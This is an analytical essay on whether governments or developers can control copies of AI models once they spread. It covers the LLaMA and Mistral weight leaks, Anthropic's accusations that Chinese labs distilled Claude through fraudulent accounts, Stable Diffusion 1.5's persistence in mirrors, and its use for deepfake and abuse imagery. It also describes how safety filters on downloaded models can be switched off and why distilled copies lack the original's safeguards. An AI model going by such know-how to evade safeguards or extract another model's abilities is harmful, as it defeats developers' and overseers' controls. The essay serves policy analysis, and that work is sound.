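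A customer that holds a copy of a model may become unreliable, and the copy would still work. For example, a developer might install a model for a friendly foreign government that later turns hostile. The copy's location would still be known, but there might be no practical way to reach it. A contractor might also go bankrupt, and a liquidator might sell its servers without knowing what is on the disks.

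An insider might also carry a copy out, and Anthropic's bandwidth limits would not slow a thief on a customer's network. Smuggling data out of a classified network is hard, but ordinary businesses with private installations may be much less careful. In 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers leaked one of its models. Because Anthropic lacks visibility into these installations, it would have no way to notice a theft that the customer missed, and the holder of the stolen copy would be unknown.

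A weaker contract could do similar damage more slowly. When a deal ends, a customer with no duty to delete the weights may lawfully leave them in storage, where later staff forget about them. An adequate clause would cover the working copy, backups and any derivatives the customer had made. It would require written proof of deletion and continue to bind the customer, or whoever bought its assets, after the agreement ended. Even then, the developer would usually have to trust the customer. The Pentagon's removal order, as the court summarises it, covers systems, procurement lists and contracts. The summary does not mention erasing weights or certifying that none remain, so "removing" Claude could mean erasing the files or only ending users' access to them.

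The same question arises with other developers. Axios reported that, in February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had models only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems but were negotiating over classified ones. OpenAI reached a deal with the military after Anthropic lost its $200 million contract, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. In a staff memo that reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". If such a layer let OpenAI block requests inside a classified network, OpenAI would have more control there than Anthropic ever had. The public argument over these deals has been about how the military may use the models, and neither news report gives any terms for returning or deleting the weights.

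A developer could try to keep control by building in a kill switch, such as software that stops working unless the developer renews a licence key every few months. But a capable holder with access to the weights could run them with other software. Customers would also resist the switch, since a remote off switch is what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. If the AI Kill Switch Act covered classified networks, a switch controlled by the customer would meet the military's objection, but it would not help against a customer that had turned hostile.

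## LLaMA's leak and the distillation of Claude: copies made without permission

Judges and presidents can give the Pentagon orders about its copies of Claude, but a model passed on without permission may have thousands of holders whom nobody can identify. Meta's LLaMA language models leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company announced them for researchers. A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, without obtaining any of its weights.

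### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and decided each application separately. Meta said it set these conditions "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). But approved applicants received copies of the weights, and only the licence barred them from passing the files on.

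About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent, a small file that lets anyone download the model over BitTorrent. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, and a spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The files were easy to share. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest LLaMA takes up about 13.5 GB, which can be downloaded in under two minutes over a 1-gigabit connection.

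### What the takedown notices removed

US copyright law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing files, and a website that complies promptly largely escapes liability for them. Meta sent such requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero told a user that Meta wanted a page removed, and asked both sides to respond in public. A commenter complained that the employee's link to another LLaMA page was already dead.

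The effect was much larger on GitHub. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one repository (a project's folder of files), llama-dl, and claimed that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in that network. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes the content as specifications and code, so the repositories may have held little of the model itself, and Meta may mainly have removed directions for finding the weights.

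The affected user sent GitHub a counter-notice saying that the material did not qualify for copyright, and GitHub restored it. After a counter-notice, US law in effect makes the claimant sue or give up, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. A lawsuit over the weights would have been risky for Meta, because copyright protects what people create, and an automatic process sets a model's weights.

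BitTorrent has no central host that could have acted on a takedown notice, and the weights also returned to Hugging Face. One page there, huggyllama's *llama-7b*, still offered the smallest LLaMA in June 2026 and showed 189,033 downloads in the previous month, though automated systems may account for many of them. The page's author asks visitors to use the files only if Meta had approved their access and they have since lost their copy. The page lists 17 fine-tuned models and 590 adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) that users have built on this copy.

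Meta may not have tried very hard. Within months it published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that permitted wider use, which left it little reason to fight over the old model. A more determined owner could have kept sending notices, and they might have helped, since GitHub told NTIA that material posted online stays obscure unless platforms and users spread it. But such pressure works best on people who were unlikely to do harm. Stanford researchers who had built a LLaMA variant called Alpaca held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts them with the bad actors who would use the leaked files anyway.

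### How a customer's copy of a Mistral model became everyone's

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. On at least one benchmark it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

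The leaked version was quantised (compressed) and watermarked. A watermark may help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but it does not stop anyone from running the model. Another user soon published an unquantised version, which is easier to train further. Others merged the model with different ones. The page for one of these merged models, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, was still up in August 2026 and had a warning in capital letters that the model was based on a leaked asset and had no licence.

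Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be taken down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign that Mistral planned to remove them. In April 2025 the uploader's page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, still listed the files.

The leak therefore provides little evidence about how well a takedown would have worked, but more about the risk of handing out copies. If each of 100 customers had an independent 1 percent chance of letting a model out, the chance that at least one would is about 63 percent, however well the developer guarded its own servers.

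### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation needs no leak. A developer that wants to distil a stronger model (the teacher) into its own (the student) does roughly this:

1. It picks a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares many thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
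4. It trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

Step 4 trains the student one token at a time. The student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave the teacher's token. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69. Over millions or billions of tokens, the student's answers move closer to the teacher's.

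The teacher can also score the student's own answers, and the training then favours those that scored well.

Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but most leading providers of closed models, including Anthropic, forbid outsiders to distil theirs (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN).

### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

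On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not offer Claude commercially in China. It made further accusations in June and September.

| Date | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
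| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Seven China-based laboratories | 151 million in one Alibaba operation |

The June figure of 28.8 million exchanges comes from a letter that Reuters (2026) saw, in which Anthropic dated Alibaba's campaign to between 22 April and 5 June and counted almost 25,000 accounts. The average was about 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure of 151 million comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News. The September figure may include the June one.

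According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the first three companies mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools, and the reasoning that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself. DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader and had it write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a newer Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

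The accused companies said little at first. CNN asked all three for comment in February and reported no reply. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and it had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that distillation was a widely used technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". His defence of distillation leaves open whether Alibaba distilled Claude.

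### Evidence from others

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a company through technical records, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its account needs support from other sources, because Anthropic holds the logs, competes with the companies it accuses, and used its February post to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's account. According to Liu, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives earlier that month that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its models too, although OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from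 American models. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American developers told them, but it is now hard to believe that Anthropic made the whole thing up.

It is much less certain how much the campaigns helped. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of prompts cannot establish that. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges reported in February. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies have the materials to do this. EconoTimes points out that none of the disclosures measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector.

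### How much of Claude a distilled model contains

If each of Claude's answers ran to 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would yield 16 billion tokens. Meta trained the two larger LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023, so Claude's answers would equal about 1 percent of the text used to train an old and modest model. Even 151 million exchanges would equal only about 11 percent. A company therefore could not build a competitive model from these answers alone. It needs its own capable model, already trained on most of what it must know, and can use Claude's answers to improve particular skills.

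In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had learned its style without much of its knowledge. On tasks that the training answers hardly covered, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

Reasoning seems to transfer better, provided the student model can learn from complete worked solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own large reasoning model, R1. One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American school mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's solutions. These are DeepSeek's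 own results, and it had access to R1's full reasoning, but they suggest why a company distilling Claude would want the reasoning as well as the answers.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that is probably right. The classifiers that screen requests are separate programs, so a distilled model does not get them. It could learn to refuse harmful requests only from examples of Claude refusing, and a developer collecting solutions to coding problems would have few of those. But refusals also limit what the distilled model can learn, because if Claude declines to explain how to make a pathogen, its answer contains no instructions to train on. Coding is different, because a model that learns to find flaws in software can be used for attack as well as defence.

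### If every original disappeared

If Anthropic, or a government in control of it, erased every copy of Claude's weights, a model distilled from Claude would still work. The distilled model has its own weights, which its developer trained on its own computers, and it does not contact Claude when it runs. The developer would also still have Claude's stored answers and could train its next model on them.

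The main difficulty with a leaked model is finding who holds it. With the distilled copies of Claude, Alibaba is easy to find, but Anthropic has no access to its machines and no authority over it. Anthropic can close accounts and complain that customers broke its terms, but neither step changes a model that has already been trained. The US government is not much better placed. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and the sanctions proposed by some in Washington would punish the companies without deleting their models. If a distilled model's maker publishes the weights, as Moonshot does, people whom nobody can trace will also have copies.

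### How well developers guard their weights

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks began with weights that the developers had given to outsiders. Stealing weights by breaking into a developer's own systems is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, but that finding covers only the period up to December 2025.

Anthropic's security measures for Claude Opus 4, introduced in May 2025, are an example of how a leading developer protects its models. The limits on outgoing data and the two-person rule are among more than 100 controls. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and the standard they follow does not cover the most capable state-backed teams. Outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' own accounts of how well such measures work.

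None of this prevents distillation, because a developer sends its model's answers out on purpose. They leave through the ordinary service, while the limits on outgoing data apply to the systems that hold the weights. They also take up less space than the weights. At about 4 bytes per token, 28.8 million answers of 1,000 tokens each are about 115 GB, less than a quarter of the 500 GB that a trillion-parameter model takes up. Anthropic has built tools that look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and it shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which sounds difficult because a good answer is useful to customers and for training.

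### Taking control after a leak

If the US government had taken over Meta on 10 March 2023, it would have gained the original LLaMA files, the list of approved applicants and whatever copyright Meta had. It could have questioned the applicants and sent the hosts more takedown notices. But it would have been too late to remove the copies people had already downloaded over BitTorrent. The government could, however, have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2 that July. Mistral would then have had no Llama 2 to retrain, so the model that leaked in 2024 would not have existed in that form.

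A new owner of Anthropic would be in much the same position with distillation. It could not take back answers that other companies have stored, but it could withhold the next Claude or offer it to fewer customers. MiniMax's switch to the newest version within a day suggests that imitators care a great deal about having it. The owner would have to act before launch, because at the pace of the Alibaba campaign, an imitator could have collected about 1.9 million answers in the three days that Fable 5 was first online.

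## Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawing a model after publication

Runway, a New York company that makes AI image and video tools, deliberately published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, whereas Meta had not intended LLaMA's weights to become public. Runway took the model's page down almost two years later, but anyone can still download the model in under a minute. Most of the legal powers that might apply to such a model are directed at its developer, who can do little about other people's copies.

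### How Runway published the model

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Researchers in Munich and at Runway designed the method behind it, and the London company Stability AI released the first public version in August 2022. When Runway published version 1.5 two months later, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, but soon withdrew the request.

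The main file is about 4.3 GB, which takes 34 seconds to download over a 1-gigabit line, and the model runs on a gaming graphics card. The model's licence forbids certain uses, including any that exploit or harm minors. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the files contain no mechanism to do this. The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so people who follow the terms may keep copying the model whatever Runway later decides.

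The original documentation, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use" without further safety mechanisms. The model came with one such mechanism, a separate program that checks each finished image for sexual content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who had downloaded the model could trivially switch this filter off.

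Kamachee and colleagues contrast Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI launched in April 2022 as a hosted model, allowing it to filter prompts and suspend users. The filters were imperfect, but the researchers know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion and its derivatives became standard tools for making such images.

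### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned images on the web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers identified the images without looking at them, mostly by using software that compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

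The suspected instances make up about one in 1.8 million of the images on the list, so their effect on the model is uncertain. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought they probably did influence what such models can produce. But a model can also combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abuse images without having been trained on any. The researchers evidently had this in mind when they advised against training one model on both kinds of material.

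LAION took its lists offline that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, with more than 2,000 links removed. This helped developers of future models, but it did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been fixed since 2022. Thiel's report had therefore also recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures be deprecated and "distribution ceased where feasible", in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

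### Runway takes down its page

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company did not mention abuse images. No court or agency is known to have ordered the removal.

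Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had been up for 22 months and had about 11,200 likes. Removing it broke every program that fetched the model from that address. Programmers could easily fix this by replacing the address with that of a mirror, a copy of the files on another page. By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a volunteer group called SD v1.5 had a mirror on Hugging Face itself.

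Hugging Face listed 2.98 million downloads for the volunteers' page in January 2025, 3.77 million in April and 2.36 million in November. These appear to be monthly counts. Automated systems may account for many of the downloads, as with the LLaMA page, but the figures show no sign that the withdrawal made the model hard to get.

Other mirrors include an archive kept by Comfy-Org, the group behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. The archive was still online in June 2026. Its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several generations out of date and preserved for purposes such as testing old software. The archive offers two files. One is "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that a short code computed from its contents matches the original's. The other contains the same weights stored at lower precision, so a search for the original's code would miss it.

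All these mirrors are on Hugging Face, which could delete them quickly but has left them up. Runway had little reason to pursue them, since it had described its own removal as housekeeping. The irrevocable licence would also have made it hard for Runway to demand their removal, whereas Meta could claim that people sharing LLaMA had no permission. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer's own withdrawal achieves very little, though it offers little evidence about what a determined host could achieve. A government that had taken over Runway in September 2024 would have gained the original files and control of a page that Runway had already removed.

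### Tens of thousands of derivatives

People who want a picture of a particular person rarely use the original model alone. They add an adapter, usually made by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model holds its weights in a table W. Instead of changing W, the method leaves it alone and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 weights. If B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, together they hold 12,288, about 2 percent as many. Training therefore takes little compute, and the resulting file is small.

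In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted models made to depict real people. They collected the details of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the main site for sharing image models, and found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. Some models depicted people who were hardly famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Making an adapter took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

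They then took 15,349 of the more popular models labelled Stable Diffusion or Flux (a newer family of image models) from Civitai and Hugging Face, and sorted them by hand. About 2,000 were meant to imitate identifiable people, 96 percent of them women. Some "Celebrity" models may have had harmless uses, although many carried tags or descriptions suggesting sexual ones. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and their figures cover the number of models available, not the number of pictures people made with them. They also did not count private copies or separate version 1.5 from the rest of the Stable Diffusion family.

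An adapter is useless without its base model, since BA has to be added to that model's weights. Withdrawing the base model still doesn't disable the adapters built on it, because anyone using an adapter already has the base model on their disk, and a new user can get it from a mirror.

Withdrawing an old model also does little if a better one has just appeared. Flux came out in August 2024, the month Runway removed its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux adapters on Civitai targeted identifiable people. Abuse has since spread to video, which the older model was not built to make. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers*.

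The old model is still part of the trade, however. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules restrict. They found around 24,000 by May 2026, about a fifth of them built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Their broad definition includes copyright infringement and many purely fictional characters, and they counted each version and copy separately.

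The study provides more evidence than Runway's case about hosts that try to remove models. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, large numbers of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that publishes no content rules and links to copies held elsewhere. About 12 percent of all models in the study remained available after their original site banned them.

Moderation has some effect. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the Oxford researchers found no models there for realistic depictions of children. Wang and colleagues later classified more than a thousand models across the eight sites as sexualising minors, a category not limited to realistic images. Kamachee and colleagues argue that moderation is worthwhile even though it cannot stop everyone.

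### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature gave final approval to SB 1047 the same day Runway removed its page. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had amended it to make that limit clear after open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

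The duty would have applied to hosted copies and the developer's own stored weights, but not to copies that other people had downloaded. A separate part of the bill would have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough to train a covered model. That might have stopped a downloaded copy from running in a huge data centre, but not on a home computer.

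Stable Diffusion 1.5 was in any case far too small. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The documentation estimates that Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 calculations a second:

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23

This is about one six-hundredth of the threshold, assuming the chips ran at full speed throughout. At $4 an hour for each chip, the training would have cost $600,000. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and the image generators support his objection because they show that a model can do a great deal of harm without being expensive to train.

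### Recall under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider, and if the provider makes promises about systemic risks, the Commission can make them binding.

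The EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models might not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Chips rarely run at much more than half their top speed, so training Stable Diffusion probably took slightly fewer calculations than that. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

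For a larger open-weight model, the provider could do something under each heading:

| Measure | What the provider could do | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Block downloads from the EU, or make users log in and apply | Existing copies, and users who disguise their location |
| Withdraw | Delete its own pages and ask hosts to delete mirrors and derivatives | Hosts that refuse, BitTorrent and private disks |
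| Recall | Ask known users to delete the files, and publish the files' codes so that companies can search for them | Users it cannot identify, and anyone unwilling |

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or its removal from use. It gives no separate definition for a model, but if the same meaning applies, a provider could comply fully by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived and millions were still running. This seems the only workable reading for open weights, because otherwise the Commission would be fining companies for failing to do something impossible. No recall of an open-weight model is publicly known, so this reading is untested.

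If the EU recalled the model, a European bank using it would probably replace it, since its lawyers would not want to defend keeping a recalled product. A volunteer running a mirror might ignore the notice. The recall power in Article 93 is directed at providers, so the EU would have to rely on other laws against hosts, such as the Digital Services Act. That act requires platforms to deal with notices about illegal content, but a recalled model is not automatically illegal content.

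The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to have been written with this limit in mind. According to Özcan and colleagues, it states that developers will find it hard to monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to add safeguards beforehand and warn users clearly.

### American orders to delete models

US authorities have already made companies delete models, usually because the companies had obtained the training data unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has done this through settlements:

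- In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures without proper consent.
- In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had built on data collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete photographs from its face recognition system, along with any models derived from them.

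The FTC reasons that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. One could make a similar argument about Stable Diffusion, since nobody may lawfully hold child abuse images. But the FTC's orders bind the company that signs them. Everalbum had also used its technology in products for business customers, whom the order did not name.

The Rite Aid order came closest to reaching other holders. It required the company to tell third parties that had received the images to delete them and anything developed from them. Rite Aid could do this because it knew whom it had dealt with, whereas Runway did not know who had its model. Hugging Face lets people download such files without an account, so the fullest record would be Hugging Face's server logs, which would show little more than network addresses. The logs would not include someone who copied the files from a friend.

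Copyright cases have had milder consequences for models so far. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

### Making possession a crime

A law against possession applies directly to whoever holds a copy, so it needs no cooperation from the developer, and it can cover copies obtained years before. The UK has such a law for images. On 6 November 2026 it became a crime in England and Wales to possess certain kinds of extreme pornography, including material that people already had. The Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act, so anyone who still holds the images commits an offence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. In *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm PCB Byrne advises people to delete any such material they have.

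The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This is the closest any of these laws comes to banning possession of a model. The Act's provisions take effect at different times, and it is unclear whether this one was in force by November. No prosecution under it has been widely reported.

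The offence covers only what was "made or adapted" to produce abuse images. That includes an adapter trained on such images, but almost certainly not Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Runway published it, because its developers built it for general use, even though it can help to make the same pictures. An offence covering every model capable of producing abuse images would criminalise artists, researchers and software testers. However, the narrower wording allows an offender to keep the general model legally and delete the adapter after each use.

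Britain has taken a similar approach to sexual images of adults. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* notes that the original proposals would have held the people making the images responsible and left the models legal. The government later said it would ban apps designed to undress people in photographs.

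From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has no enforcement record yet, but a company that breaches the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its turnover. That should worry businesses that sell undressing apps, but it is less relevant to a man with a copy of Stable Diffusion at home. The Act's duties for users exempt purely personal activity, so police would have to charge him under national criminal law.

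In the United States, the Constitution may protect some private possession of obscene AI-generated images. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the possession charge, citing a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects keeping obscene material at home. The government appealed, and the other charges, including production and sending images to a minor, went ahead. Images of real children have no such protection. But if people may legally keep generated images at home, it would be hard to punish them merely for keeping the model that made them.

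### Deterrence and detection

Police rarely discover what a person does with a model on their own computer. In the Wisconsin case, Instagram reported the account after the man allegedly sent images to a 15-year-old boy. In 2024 a court in Bolton, in northern England, jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included making abuse images with AI-assisted software. He had offered his services to an undercover officer in a chatroom. Both men were noticed because they contacted someone else. The operator of a hosted model could have reported either man for his prompts, but no operator sees what a person types into a copy at home.

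British police already have more leads than they can easily handle. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility* says the agency receives about 1,700 reports a week of alleged abuse on online platforms, and that police arrest around 1,000 suspects a month. Most such leads come from technology companies that scan what their users upload. If police found 1 percent of illegal generators a year, someone who kept one for five years would have about a 5 percent chance of being caught. A committed offender already faces up to ten years in prison for making the images, so another five for the tool are unlikely to deter him.

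The offence is more useful in other ways. When officers seize a computer for some other reason, they can charge its owner over an adapter found on it, even if he has deleted the pictures. They can also pursue the people who build and sell adapters, who are easier to find because they have to advertise. Wang and colleagues found that 14 developers had each published more than 100 of the models in their study, so a few arrests might remove much of the supply. A host or company that would ignore a request from Runway has a strong reason to delete a file if keeping it could send someone to prison.

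Courts can also restrict a known offender. In February 2024, magistrates in Poole, England, ordered a man convicted of making indecent images of children not to use AI image tools for five years without police permission. Their order named Stable Diffusion. It removed no copies of the model, but unlike Runway's withdrawal or an EU recall, it gave the police a specific person to check on.

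## Chinese open-weight models: governing copies through hosts and users

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Two days earlier the Garante had asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and where the data went. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

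The Italian order covered DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' questions to the company's servers. But on 20 January DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, under a licence that allows almost any use. Microsoft put R1 on its cloud the day before the order, and Amazon did so on the day of the order. An Italian firm could still use the model through either company, or run the weights on its own machines, without sending anything to DeepSeek.

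That result was acceptable to the Garante because its objection was to what happened to Italians' data. An authority worried about the model's abilities would have gained almost nothing from the same order.

The United States government could take over every American developer and still not control the servers, staff or stored weights of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2. These companies publish many of their models, so the copies that Americans use often run on American machines that the Chinese developers don't control either. Limiting those copies requires governing the people and companies that host and use them.

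### How far open models trail closed ones

Copies of foreign models matter partly because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Researchers can measure this lag by choosing a test score and counting the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates four to seven months on cyberattack tasks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, fits these figures. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers put it roughly level with the best public models of early 2026.

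If the cyber lag held for Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, a downloadable model with similar hacking abilities would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Commanding Anthropic would then have given the government four to seven months. That delay would be useful if defenders spent it fixing software, but it would not remove the ability.

The lag could be longer than these estimates suggest, since a developer can train its model to do well on familiar tests. It could also change if the US government halted its own developers. Chinese companies learn from the leaders' published methods and, if Anthropic is right, from Claude's answers, so they might slow down as well, though nobody has measured how much.

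Chinese developers already show signs of slowing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Such delays would widen the lag, but they would not remove existing copies of K3.

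### The dispute over Kimi K3

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 22 July | A White House adviser accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable, and the Treasury Secretary raises sanctions |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 4 August | Officials show companies a plan for reviewing new models that leaves out open ones |
| 3 September | Nvidia confirms that it is buying Hugging Face |
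| 15 October | No Chinese open-weight developer is yet on the Entity List |
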